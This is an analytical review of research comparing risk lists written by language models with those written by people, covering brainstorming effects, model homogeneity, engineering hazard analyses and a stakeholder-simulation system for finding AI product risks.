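Experts have similar blind spots. Slovic and colleagues collected examples from engineering. People were slow to connect acid rain with coal power, even though they had long known about mining accidents. Dams and levees encourage people to build on flood plains, so floods become rarer but each one does more damage. A Futures Wheel should bring out slow or indirect harms like these. However, the examples were chosen to make a point and don't show how often experts miss such harms.

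People also tend to care less about harms in the distant future. Economists describe this with a discount rate. At 5% a year, a harm 30 years from now counts for 1 / 1.05³⁰, or 23%, of the same harm today. But discounting affects how much weight people give a harm they have already thought of, so it would shorten a list only if people stopped looking for distant harms or left them off because they seemed unimportant.

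According to construal level theory, which the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman developed, people think about the far future in abstract terms and about next week in concrete ones. If this also holds for risk lists, people who have to imagine the year 2040 will write vaguer but broader risks, such as "society becomes lonelier" instead of "Dad stops going to choir". In that case, some systemic risks are missing from people's lists because nobody asked about a distant date.

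A survey of the US public hints that this could be right. In *Particip-AI*, Mun, Jiang and colleagues (2024) asked 295 people to suggest uses for an AI much like the chatbots of the time, and then for a more advanced one five to ten years in the future. The share of suggestions that addressed societal problems rose from 0.3% to 8.7%. However, the researchers also described the future AI as far more capable, which may explain the increase better than the date does. The survey question was also about uses rather than risks. Neither the workshop study nor the Futures Wheel study compared people asked to think about different dates.

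### Waiting for a turn to speak

Groups that brainstorm aloud come up with fewer ideas than the same number of people working alone. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) lists 22 experiments that compared the two, counting duplicate ideas from the individuals only once. The individuals did better in 18 of them. The other four, all with groups of two, found no difference.

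To find out why, Diehl and Stroebe gave 60 psychology students 15 minutes to think of ways to reduce unemployment in Germany. The students were in sets of four, with three sets for each arrangement. In some arrangements, they sat in separate rooms and watched a panel of lights that showed when another member of their set was speaking. Some of these students had to wait until the lights went out before speaking, while others could ignore the lights.

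| Arrangement | Average number of ideas from four people |
|---|---|
| Talking together in one room | 56 |
| Separate rooms, taking turns, hearing the others | 38 |
| Separate rooms, taking turns, not hearing the others | 46 |
| Separate rooms, ignoring the lights | 103 |
| Separate rooms, no lights | 106 |

Having to wait cut the number of ideas by about half or more. Diehl and Stroebe call this effect production blocking, and suggest that people can hold only a few ideas in mind and don't develop new ones while holding on to those. A later review, *Why brainstorming in groups impairs creativity*, also treats production blocking as the main cause of the loss. The drop occurred even when students couldn't hear one another, so the main problem was not distraction by other people's ideas or fear of what the group would think. Speaking time wasn't short either, since talk filled only 73% of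 the sessions in one room.

Fear of judgment had some effect, but it didn't explain why groups did so much worse than individuals. In another of their experiments, people working alone produced 66 ideas when they expected a personal assessment, compared with 102 when they didn't.

Blocking probably explains little about the two main studies of AI risk lists, because the workshop teams could type notes while others talked and the Futures Wheel participants worked alone. It matters more in an ordinary meeting where people call out risks and one person writes them down.

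Shorter lists are more likely to miss the rare kinds of risk, even though blocking doesn't obviously remove one kind more than another. Suppose 3% of the ideas people have are about the environment. If ideas are independent, a list of 106 ideas has a 4% chance of containing none about the environment, and a list of 56 has an 18% chance.

### Developers, researchers and incident reports

Different groups of people write very different lists, though this report has so far treated people as a single source. Rao and colleagues sorted three collections into the same seven categories and compared them.

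The developers' risks came from model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. A model card is a page describing what a model does and where it fails. In July 2024, only 64,116 of 461,181 cards had a section on risks, and developers had left the template unfilled in 52,983 of those. The rest contained 37,401 mentions of risks, including duplicates. The researchers' risks came from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 967 risks from 43 published frameworks. Rao and colleagues took the actual harms from 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database, which collects news reports.

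| Category | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content, or system failures and limitations | 81% | about 40% | 51% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

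The first row combines two categories, and its figure for researchers is the remainder after subtracting the other five. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, did much of the sorting and agreed with human labels on 84% of a sample of 50 developer risks. Small differences in the table could therefore come from sorting errors, but the gap between 2% and 18% is probably too large for that.

Comparing a model with "people" could give opposite results, depending on which people take part. A team of model developers might write a list as technical as the workshop assistant's. Researchers were the largest group in Govers and colleagues' workshops, which may be one reason participants seemed to name more systemic risks.

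But the table doesn't prove that developers fail to think about society. A model card describes a model that others may use for almost anything, so its author has little reason to discuss unemployment, while the published frameworks often aim to cover every kind of harm. Also, about 96% of the risk sections were exact duplicates, and Rao and colleagues counted repeated mentions in this comparison, so one widely copied sentence could count many times.

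The incidents aren't a reliable standard for judging the lists either. A chatbot that insults a customer makes the news, while a gradual fall in translators' wages may never be recorded as an incident. Rao and colleagues therefore consider the researchers' attention to systemic harms forward-looking rather than misplaced.

They are more critical of how little attention both groups give to malicious use and misinformation. Malicious use accounts for 22% of incidents. Researchers come fairly close to that at 17%, but developers are at only 4%, so the criticism applies much more to them. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone make up 15% of incidents. In one case, scammers used deepfake videos to take thousands of dollars from immigrants in Canada. In a related entry, a developer warns only that a video model "outputs realistic faces", without saying who might misuse it or how.

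### What laypeople add

Most people don't write frameworks or model cards, so their concerns hardly appear in those sources. Mun and colleagues recruited 295 younger and older adults from several ethnic groups. Each participant picked the use they thought AI would change most, then described what could go wrong if someone misused the AI or it worked badly.

When asked about misuse and unintended effects, participants mentioned social or psychological harm, such as manipulation, in 35% of answers, economic harm in 33%, and physical harm in 17%. An answer could count in more than one category. When participants imagined the AI performing badly, the share of answers mentioning physical harm rose to 30%. People may therefore name quite different risks for the same product depending on whether they are asked about misuse or failure.

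The participants named some harms that expert frameworks leave out, such as loss of trust in institutions, which about 5–6% of answers mentioned. One person expected a faulty medical AI to reduce trust in doctors. Few participants mentioned the work of the people who label training data, though experts do discuss it.

Participants also described what would happen if nobody built the AI. One pointed out that immigrants would find it harder to get translation help. In about 17% of answers, participants said that not building it would cause no harm. The harm people expected from not building an AI application was the strongest predictor of whether they wanted it to go ahead. An ordinary risk list leaves out these harms because it is written on the assumption that the product will exist.

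Each participant chose their own AI use, so these figures can't show how a layperson's list for a companion chatbot would differ from an expert's. GPT-4 coded three-quarters of the answers, and its agreement with the researchers was moderate to substantial.

The simulated participants' lists lack environmental risks, but judging by the two studies, most people would probably leave them off a short list too. In the survey, fewer than 2% of answers about what could go wrong mentioned environmental harm. It accounts for about 3% of the risks in the researchers' repository and at most 0.3% of those on model cards.

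### Why a model repeats familiar risks

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text in a huge collection of human writing. If thousands of articles discuss chatbots that give bad medical advice and only a few discuss the electronic waste from talking toys, the model will be much more likely to include bad medical advice in a list of risks.

Companies then tune the model with examples of good answers and with people's preferences, which can make likely answers even likelier. As an illustration, suppose an untuned model writes a familiar risk 80% of the time and an unusual one 20% of the time. If tuning in effect squares these probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100%, the model will write the familiar risk 94% of the time and the unusual one 6%.

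Sampling settings also affect what a model can write. When top-p, a common setting, is 0.9, the model chooses each piece of text from the smallest set of candidates whose probabilities add up to at least 90%. It never picks a candidate outside that set, however often someone runs it.

A rare risk is easier to recover than one that the settings exclude. If one entry in 500 concerns electronic waste and entries are independent, a list of 50 has about a 10% chance of including it, and 30 such lists have a 95% chance between them. The levelling-off after about 20 runs in the Futures Wheel study suggests that real entries are not independent.

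It is still unclear how much of the narrowing comes from tuning and how much from the text the models first learned from. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) looks for the origin of the narrowing in base models, which are models before tuning. For risk lists, the whole explanation is an inference, because none of the studies described here compared a list with the text its model had learned from.

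### Whether a second model fills the gaps

Asking several models may not fill the gaps in one model's risk list, because different models may miss the same risks. The best-known evidence for this comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a product description. For 79% of the requests, a model's own answers had an average similarity above 0.8, measured with text embeddings. Between different models, the average was 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from different companies used some of the same phrases to advertise a phone case.

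*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) shows that these numbers are hard to interpret. Pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas still had a median similarity of about 0.7, and 20–32% of them scored above 0.8. Two answers about time will resemble each other because both are about time. An average similarity of 0.71 between two models is therefore weak evidence that their answers contained the same ideas.

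Schaeffer and colleagues still found some repetition. The answers in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. When they asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. But others compared it to a sculptor, a pickpocket or a glacier, so the models could produce other ideas. Changing the prompt also made the answers more varied.

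Neither study collected answers from people. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) did, and compared them with models' answers to the same prompts in several languages:

| Answers compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Same model, repeated | 0.857 |
| Different models | 0.750 |
| Different people | 0.657 |

By this measure, switching to another model closes about half the gap in variety between one model's ideas and people's. Some of the remaining gap may come from style, since embeddings can make people's ideas look more varied than they are. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) describes work by Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett that is less affected by this problem. They compared people's and models' answers to standard creativity tests and found that models' answers were more alike than people's, even after allowing for differences in how the answers were structured.

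Tasks closer to risk identification give similar results. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) compared the main ideas of real papers with ideas that models proposed from the same earlier work. The models mostly suggested combining existing approaches, while people's ideas covered a wider range of types. The comparison favours people somewhat, because their ideas had already survived the months of work that go into a paper. *IDEAFix* (2026) tested ways of prompting models to be more creative, and found that their solutions leaned heavily towards digital technology. Better prompts made individual ideas more unusual, but the ideas were still similar to one another.

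Fröhling and colleagues' small trial is the only direct evidence from risk lists, and in it three models produced much the same mix of subjects. This suggests that a second model given the same instruction will repeat the first one's emphasis. The trial doesn't show that the models name the same individual risks, because two lists with the same mix of subjects can have few entries in common.

### The 10% estimate

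The most striking agreement between models on an AI risk is about the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models for this probability and compared their answers with those of 1,321 AI researchers who had answered the same question in a survey.

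| | Models | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation (percentage points) | 4.6 | 23.0 |

Kauk averaged five answers from each model, which makes the models look slightly more uniform than single answers would. Judging by how closely a model's repeated answers agreed, single answers would have a standard deviation of about six points, still only a quarter of the researchers'.

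In 18% of their explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk concludes that they are probably repeating published opinions, including earlier polls, rather than making independent judgments. Someone who gets similar answers from five models therefore learns much less than they could from five independent experts. The agreement also seems to be growing, since models released from March 5, 2026 onwards differed less than older ones. But the estimate rose from about 7% for the cheapest models to 13% for the most expensive, which tend to be more capable, so the models haven't all simply picked up the same number.

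Estimating the probability of one risk is a different task from listing many. Kauk also asked each model to choose the most likely cause of such a catastrophe from four options, which is a little closer to listing. Loss of control over AI accounted for 88% of the answers, competition between developers or countries for 10%, and malicious use for almost none. The models could pick only one cause, and might well have listed all four if allowed to. The study has no human answers to this question, and the models' agreement doesn't mean they are wrong.

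### Whether models only recombine known risks

*IDEAFix* supports the view that models are good at recombining existing knowledge but seem less able to go beyond it. This is milder than the common objection to AI-written lists, that a model can only rearrange what people have already written.

The novelty ratings in the Futures Wheel study don't show whether the model's risks were new to everyone or only to the raters, although the model's risks scored higher than people's for one product, the griefbot. Raters judged whether they had heard of a risk before, which depends on what each of them has read. A legal risk familiar to lawyers may be new to a nurse. A model trained on both professions' writing can list risks that are new to each without inventing any, which is useful to a team that lacks a lawyer or a nurse.

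Most new risks are combinations of things that already exist. Blackmail and grief are both old, for example, but in that study it took a specialist to connect them and see that criminals could use a griefbot's data about a death for blackmail.

The omission of electronic waste suggests a more serious weakness. People have written a great deal about discarded electronics, so the model almost certainly had the information it needed, but it didn't connect that information with a talking toy. If this is typical, models miss risks less because they lack information than because they are unlikely to make certain connections.

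Researchers could test the objection more directly with a model whose training text ends before a product's launch. They would ask it to list the product's risks, then check how many of the harms that later occurred were on the list and whether anyone had described those harms before the cutoff. Incident reports alone wouldn't be enough, because they would miss many of the slow harms that the longest-range lists are meant to include.

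## Comparisons in engineering, product safety and security

Engineers and security specialists have long experience of listing what could go wrong. Their fields have known sets of risks to compare with a model's list, which studies of AI risks lack. Researchers can count what a model leaves out if experts have already analysed a chemical plant, or if programmers have deliberately built 63 weaknesses into a banking app. Govers and colleagues observed in their workshops that models favour product faults, and studies in these fields show whether that holds when most of the products have nothing to do with AI.

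Three methods come up repeatedly. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list how each part of a product or process could fail and what would follow. In Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), analysts start from the whole system and look for unsafe control actions, such as a brake command that comes too late, and for harm that arises from interactions between parts that each work as designed. In threat modelling, security specialists list the ways an attacker could exploit a computer system, working from a diagram of it.

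### Lists that experts graded

For *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?*, Collier, Gruss and Abrahams tested ChatGPT 3.5, a model long since replaced, in November 2023. They used six consumer products with a history of recalls: fire extinguishers, dehumidifiers, hammers, window blinds, dry erase boards and bath toys. ChatGPT listed the ways each product could fail, then scored each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers multiply these three scores to decide which failures to deal with first. Thirteen product safety professionals completed 24 assessments of the results, none for bath toys.

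| What the experts assessed | Rated good or better |
|---|---|
| Completeness of the list of failures | 79% |
| Correctness of the list of failures | 71% |
| Severity scores | 46% |
| Detection scores | 35% |
| Likelihood scores | 30% |

ChatGPT was clearly better at listing failures than at scoring them, but one expert found that its fire extinguisher list left out the pressure vessel, a part so critical that it needs regular outside inspection. Experts also criticised how it handled causes and effects. It listed a slippery grip as a failure of a hammer, but the failure is losing hold of the hammer, and a slippery grip is only one possible cause. It gave a severity of 5 to a drainage fault that could flood a house. Its answers also often lacked knowledge of the particular product, and one expert thought the hammer advice would apply equally well to a steak or an aeroplane.

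The experts had no human-written list for comparison, and they knew that ChatGPT had written this one. The 79% figure for completeness also depends on the experts noticing what was missing, and even the experienced mechanics in the fault-tree experiments noticed only part of what was missing. A stricter test would check the list against the recall records, which include 2.2 million hammers whose heads could come off.

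Collier and colleagues gave the same prompts to ChatGPT 4, Microsoft Copilot and Perplexity, and each tool produced some useful answers that the others did not. A second model can therefore add individual risks that the first did not produce, even though the three models in the Futures Wheel study tended to cover the same subjects.

In *Can ChatGPT exceed humans in construction project risk management?*, Nyqvist, Peltokorpi and Seppänen (2024) asked GPT-4 and 16 professionals from Finnish construction companies for the risks of renovating a 1930s health centre in Helsinki, part of which would stay open during the work. Industry reviewers then read GPT-4's answer and two of the human answers without knowing that an AI had taken part.

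The human answers averaged 5.7 out of 10 and GPT-4's averaged 8.6. GPT-4's lead was smaller on identifying risks (8.2 to 6.1) than on analysing them (8.4 to 5.3) or controlling them (8.6 to 5.8). Reviewers praised its breadth but often called its risks generic. The harshest reviewer said it had left out two risks: whether the premises would remain usable, and the safety of people who didn't work on the site. Both arise from doing building work at the same address as an operating health centre, so the model seems to have missed an interaction specific to the site.

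The scores measure how good each answer looked to a reviewer, and some people had answered in a few lines. Nobody counted the real risks in each answer. The study also compared GPT-4 with each professional separately, whereas a construction company would more likely pool its staff's ideas. 16 short lists with different local details could together have covered more than GPT-4's long one.

### Counting missing and false items

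An AI-written risk list can closely resemble an expert's and still contain many errors. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), engineers ask what would happen in an industrial process if, for example, the flow in a pipe stopped or reversed. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-4o and Gemini, on the same plant diagram and compared their worksheets with one that experts had prepared. All four scored above 86% for similarity, but only 19% to 37% of the models' scenarios were valid.

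At least 63% of the scenarios were therefore false or meaningless. Gemini wrote the most, about 34 per worksheet, but even at the highest validity rate only 13 of them would be usable. Using the right vocabulary probably raised the similarity score. A HAZOP scenario must also trace a disturbance correctly through connected equipment, and a sentence can mention the right valve and pump but get their relationship wrong.

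Security researchers have an even better reference list, because programmers build deliberately vulnerable apps for training. Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, used two of these to compare their own GPT-5 tool with Microsoft's threat modelling tool, which works from a fixed library of threats. Neither tool received the list of weaknesses. An expert then counted a weakness as found if at least one listed threat described it or what made it exploitable. These are the results for the banking app:

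| Tool and input | Weaknesses found, out of 63 |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's tool | 35 |
| GPT-5 tool, system diagrams and description | 46 |
| GPT-5 tool, with some project documents | 54 |
| GPT-5 tool, with further project documents | 52 |
| GPT-5 tool, last two lists merged | 58 |

On the other app, the GPT-5 tool found all seven weaknesses and Microsoft's found four. On the banking app, most of the difference came from newer or more specific features. The best GPT-5 runs found all ten weaknesses in the app's AI customer support, and Microsoft's tool found none. The first documents about the particular system added eight weaknesses, but further documents did not raise the total for a single list.

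The merged list also shows how a capture-recapture estimate can mislead when both lists come from the same model and have the same gaps. The two lists contained 54 and 52 weaknesses and together covered 58, so they shared 48. The estimated total would be 54 × 52 / 48 = 58.5, which would leave almost nothing to find, but five weaknesses were missing from the merged list.

These counts favour the GPT-5 tool in some ways. Adamov and colleagues ran it three times for each set-up and Microsoft's tool once. GPT-5 may also have seen the apps during training, although the researchers changed the apps' names. The researchers didn't count threats that matched no weakness, because a threat can be worth considering even if the app is safe from it. Readers therefore can't tell how many entries a security team would have to read to find the 58.

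No human analysts took part in that test. *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) compared AI threat lists with lists by novices and experts for two systems that use biometric login. Six AI tools produced 56 threat models in total. Their threats somewhat resembled the human ones, but overall performance was low, and lowest on the threats that experts had found.

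The two results conflict less than they appear to. Training apps mostly contain textbook flaws, such as a web page that runs code an attacker has typed into it, and each flaw is usually in one place. An expert reviewing a real login system may be looking for flaws that depend on how its parts work together. Mollaeefar and colleagues also matched threats using text embeddings, which may have missed some real matches.

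*LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025) reports a test in which five models sorted six known threats to 5G phone networks into standard categories. The best accuracy was 72%. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok-2 raised fewer false alarms but missed more threats, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonar did the reverse. A project description from Carleton University lists a failure to identify second-order threats, which are attacks that build on other attacks, among the possible reasons for the errors. The test covered only six threats, so this evidence is tentative.

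Expert reference lists have gaps too. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) tested a model on linking hazards to the losses they could cause, and checked 75 possible links against the examples in the official STPA handbook. Several links that had been counted as false were valid ones that the handbook's experts had not marked. *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* compared models' lists with 745 known threats to 24 systems. The models also found some plausible threats that weren't in the reference data, although their lists lacked the depth of expert ones. A count of false items is therefore often too high until someone has read the items.

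### Faulty parts and faulty connections

A long, correct list of broken parts can still leave out how an accident happens. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), an STPA of AI tools for safety analysis, gives the example of a tool that emails its report while its own checks still show unresolved errors. The email function and the checks may both work correctly, but nothing stops the tool from sending the report before the errors are resolved.

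Older models had great difficulty with this kind of thinking. Thomas (2024), in *Using ChatGPT to do STPA*, gave ChatGPT the STPA handbook and asked for the hazards of a telecommunications satellite. ChatGPT listed faults in parts, such as a temperature control malfunction, but an STPA hazard has to be a state of the whole satellite, such as entering an unstable orbit. When Thomas explained that the satellite was the system, ChatGPT still described the failure of a part, the "satellite's onboard processing unit". After 22 prompts and two hours, it had produced two acceptable hazards, while earlier human analyses had three.

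Thomas estimates that a person new to the method would need 20 to 30 minutes to learn this step and 10 to 20 minutes to do it. He bases this on teaching, not on timing people on the same satellite. He deliberately used plain prompts. The handbook and an explicit correction were not enough to fix the failure. A lack of local knowledge can't explain it, because the satellite was generic.

Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) reached a similar conclusion with ChatGPT and Gemini in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*. When used alone, both models failed to apply systems thinking or follow up on their earlier answers. The lack of follow-up makes the lack of systems thinking worse, because each step of an STPA depends on the one before.

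*Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared ChatGPT's analyses of automatic emergency brakes and electricity demand with published human analyses. ChatGPT was inadequate alone, but experts who repeatedly exchanged ideas with it might do better than experts without it. Describing the system to ChatGPT in more detail made no significant difference. Prompts written specifically for the STPA method produced more relevant but less comprehensive results.

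*Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment* (Iqbal, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of single and combined hazards. Five models, including GPT-4o and the small Llama 3.1 8B, judged readings from safety sensors. They were right at least 97.5% of the time when one reading exceeded its limit. When several readings were raised but each was below its limit, the models consistently gave no precautionary warning.

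This looks like a strong example of models missing interactions, but the models were already old in 2026, and no engineers judged the same readings. A model that reports that no limit was exceeded is literally correct. Whether it should also warn depends on what the sensors measure and how the conditions combine, and engineers might disagree about some of the 60 scenarios.

### What newer models still miss

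*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on a harder task in September 2026. The test used 1,000 of the 3,000 cases collected from the car industry. In every case the car produces drive force that nobody requested. The models had to work out what this known fault leads to in a given situation, such as a junction with a pedestrian crossing, rather than find the faulty part. This meant considering the road, the weather, the traffic and the driver.

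Another model graded the answers against reference answers written by certified safety engineers, and its grades closely followed those of human experts on a sample of 180. After seeing three worked examples, all nine models scored at least 0.95 out of 1 for naming the people at risk. Their best score for the chain of events that would endanger those people was 0.20, equivalent to 1.8 on the grader's scale of 1 to 5.

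Wu and colleagues describe the models' accounts of hazards as often plausible, which is consistent with the low score. In one example, the engineers wrote that the car accelerates on a downhill road and hits a vehicle 33 metres ahead. The model wrote that the car accelerates on a straight road and hits the vehicle in front. The model's version is plausible, but it omits the slope and the distance, which affect whether the driver can stop in time. The published scenario mentions the distance but not the slope, so the model may have lost marks partly for omitting a detail it wasn't given.

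Rating the hazards was also difficult for the models. The best model scored 0.261 out of 1 for assigning the official risk class, and a few simple rules about speed and road users did better than 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the share of cases they wrongly placed in the lowest risk class from 15% to 41%.

However, models sometimes notice what happens between people and machines. Nair, Court and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, looked for new risks in software that plans radiotherapy for cancer patients. Human teams had already listed hundreds of possible failures. Physicists and software developers then questioned four models, including ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and collected 190 candidates. They rejected 44 as meaningless or irrelevant and 67 as duplicates,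 which left 79 new possible failures.

About half of the 79 entries were software errors, but the three that the experts scored highest concerned responsibility. Staff might skip a check because they think the software has done it, leave it to a colleague without saying so, or never decide whose job it is. A patient could then get the wrong dose even if nothing malfunctions. An earlier human analysis had listed a similar failure to check and blamed it on excessive trust in automation, so the top entry is partly a new explanation for a known risk.

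The specialists' knowledge of the software contributed a lot here, because they wrote the prompts, supplied manuals and discarded nonsensical output. Staff at two South African hospitals then explained which risks their procedures already covered. The models' risk scores would have been a poor guide, because they averaged 110, compared with 36 from the experts, and agreed with the experts' ranking hardly better than chance. Nair and colleagues counted only what the models added, not how many of the earlier human entries the models would have missed.

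Gilmore and Rowbottom (2021), in *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, compared a human team's list of 36 possible failures in lung radiotherapy with two years of local incident reports. Comparing an AI-written list with such reports would show whether it included the failures that staff reported, though rare accidents might be missing from both the list and the reports.

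### Systemic causes and systemic harms

Engineers often call a cause systemic when it lies in the way a plant or organisation works as a whole. The 2005 explosion at the Texas City oil refinery is a well-known case. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) describes deferred maintenance, inadequate procedures and a control board that gave operators inaccurate information, all within that one refinery. In the studies of AI risks, "systemic" refers to how far the harm reaches.

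A risk can be systemic in one sense and not the other. An engineer would call the unclear responsibilities in radiotherapy systemic, but they are mostly interaction risks in the three layers of Weidinger and colleagues. In their sense, a systemic risk of the same software might be that hospitals stop training people to plan treatments, so that nobody can take over when it fails. None of the comparisons above was designed to test whether models list harms like that.

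The engineering results therefore fit only part of what Govers and colleagues observed. Older models tended to list faulty parts, much as the workshop assistant listed faults in the chatbot, and even newer models lose details that connect a fault to its surroundings. These results make it more plausible that a model asked for product risks will favour capability risks over interaction risks, but they provide little evidence about whether people would name more harms to society.

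The results also don't contradict Fröhling and colleagues, whose simulated participants wrote mostly about society. Harms to society are hard to check, whereas an engineer can tell whether a model has correctly identified the particular connections in a satellite or a car. A model could easily be good at listing broad harms and poor at tracing a specific hazard.

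## What happens when people start from an AI-written list

Most of the studies so far compared finished lists. In practice, a team may read a model's list before writing anything, which can change the risks it thinks of. Zhou and colleagues built a system that writes these starting lists and tested one of its lists with real teams. Teams that read it named more risks than teams that read a list from AI practitioners. But other research suggests that people who use the same model tend to end up with similar ideas, and counting risks can't detect this.

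### How the system writes its list

The system first identifies whom the product might affect, starting with five roles: developer, designer, decision-maker, end user and regulator. A language model plays each role and names other groups that the product significantly affects or that have influence over it. It then does the same for each new role. The software merges roles with nearly the same meaning and stops when no new ones appear or after a set number of rounds. This resembles snowballing in social science, where researchers find new interviewees through earlier ones. For a companion chatbot, the resulting roles included a parent, a clinical pharmacist and a mental health researcher.

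Next, the system builds a network with a link from each role to the roles it named. It drops statistically weak links, then removes any that would create a loop, so risks travel in one direction only. In each round, a simulated stakeholder reads the risks written in the previous round by the roles that link directly to it, then adds its own. A simulated parent might therefore see a doctor's risks but never the developer's. Between rounds, other copies of the model remove duplicates.

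Zhou and colleagues tried three network shapes. In a hierarchy, risks flow down from the top. A random network has arbitrary links. A small-world network has tight clusters of related roles and a few links between them.

Finally, the system ranks each risk by the network position of whoever raised it. The researchers compared three measures of position. Degree counts a role's links, closeness reflects how few steps separate it from all the other roles, and betweenness counts how often it lies on the shortest route between two others.

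An invented example shows how degree and betweenness differ. In one group, a developer, a designer and a product manager are all linked to one another. In another, a teacher, a school counsellor and a doctor are too. A parent has two links, one to the product manager and one to the counsellor. All nine shortest routes between the two groups pass through the parent, who therefore has a betweenness of 9. The developer also has two links but a betweenness of 0.

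A risk's score is the sum of the scores of all the roles that raised it, so even the betweenness ranking depends partly on how many well-placed roles mentioned the risk.

### What the novelty scores measure

In their first evaluation, Zhou and colleagues used 244 chatbot risks from 45 AI practitioners as the human reference. The table shows some of the set-ups they compared, with all scores on a five-point scale. The quality score combines a risk's plausibility, likelihood, severity, usability and specificity to the product.

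| Set-up | Quality | Novelty |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one request | 3.29 | 2.32 |
| Several simulated stakeholders, no designed network | 3.72 | 2.98 |
| Small-world network, five fixed roles, ranked by betweenness | 3.19 | 2.36 |
| Small-world network, 30 fixed roles, ranked by betweenness | 3.73 | 3.12 |
| Random network, snowballed roles, ranked by betweenness | 3.78 | 3.22 |
| Small-world network, snowballed roles, ranked by degree | 4.05 | 3.18 |
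| Small-world network, snowballed roles, ranked by betweenness | 3.99 | 3.48 |

The last set-up scored about 1.1 points higher on novelty than the single model and 0.5 higher than the simulated stakeholders without a designed network. Most of the gain seems to come from having more stakeholders. With only the original five roles, the same network and ranking scored 2.36, hardly better than the single model. Snowballing added 1.12 points. Choosing a small-world network over a random one added 0.26, and choosing betweenness over degree added 0.30. A team that asks a model about many more groups of people might therefore get much of the benefit without any network analysis.

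The gains are also smaller than they look. Raters scored novelty from 1 to 3, and the researchers converted the scores to the five-point scale. If the conversion was linear, half a point in the table is only a quarter of a point on the raters' original scale.

More importantly, the scores cover only matched risks, so a risk that none of the 45 practitioners had thought of couldn't raise the novelty score, however original it was. The result shows that the network was better at finding or prioritising the less ordinary risks that people had already named. That is useful, but it doesn't show that the network discovered unknown harms. The example that scored highest for novelty was the simulated parent's warning about "an unhealthy over-reliance on the chatbot", and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that earlier research had documented this harm.

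### Eleven teams and two lists

The second evaluation tested whether the list helps people. Zhou and colleagues recruited 40 young chatbot users, mostly from non-Western backgrounds, and put them in 11 teams of three or four. Half used chatbots several times a day, and 13 said technology had harmed them, for example through misinformation or lost privacy.

The researchers randomly assigned five teams to read 20 of the practitioners' risks and six teams to read 20 from the network. Every team then did a Futures Wheel exercise on a companion chatbot. These are the reported averages per team:

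| | Practitioners' list | Network's list |
|---|---|---|
| All risks | 15.6 | 21.1 |
| First-order | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Second-order | 5.2 | 8.7 |
| Third-order | 5.2 | 7.2 |
| Human-computer interaction | 6.0 | 8.2 |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 2.4 | 5.6 |
| System safety, failures and limitations | 0.0 | 3.5 |
| Privacy and security | 1.5 | 1.0 |

The whole difference in length comes from the second and third rounds. Teams with the practitioners' list wrote, on average, one second-order and one third-order risk for every first-order one. Teams with the network's list wrote more second- and third-order risks in total for each first-order one.

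The category figures are questionable because they don't fit the totals. The differences in the four categories add up to 8.4 risks per team, but the difference in total length is only 5.5, and Zhou and colleagues say that privacy was the only category in which the practitioners' list led to more risks. Some of the averages are also impossible, since no whole number of risks gives five teams an average of 1.5 or six teams an average of 5.6.

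A likely explanation is that the researchers left out teams with no risks in a category when they averaged it. In that case, the 3.5 for system failures might represent as few as seven risks from two teams. Including the omitted teams would lower the figure for socioeconomic and environmental harms from 5.6 to about 4.7 per team, still nearly twice the 2.4 from the other teams. That category also combines two subjects, so the figure doesn't show whether anyone mentioned the environment. None of the 20 risks on the network's sheet mentioned it.

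Zhou and colleagues call the differences significant but report no statistical test for this experiment. Whether the differences are statistically significant depends on how much the teams varied. A difference of 5.5 risks would be unlikely to arise by chance if the standard deviation between teams was three risks (p ≈ 0.01), but it would not reach the usual threshold for significance if the standard deviation was five (p ≈ 0.1).

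Team size could matter too. Forty people in 11 teams means seven teams of four and four teams of three. If all the teams of three had the practitioners' list, the two groups would have written almost the same number of risks per person, 4.9 and 5.3. Random assignment makes such an extreme split unlikely, but with only 11 teams a milder one could easily happen.

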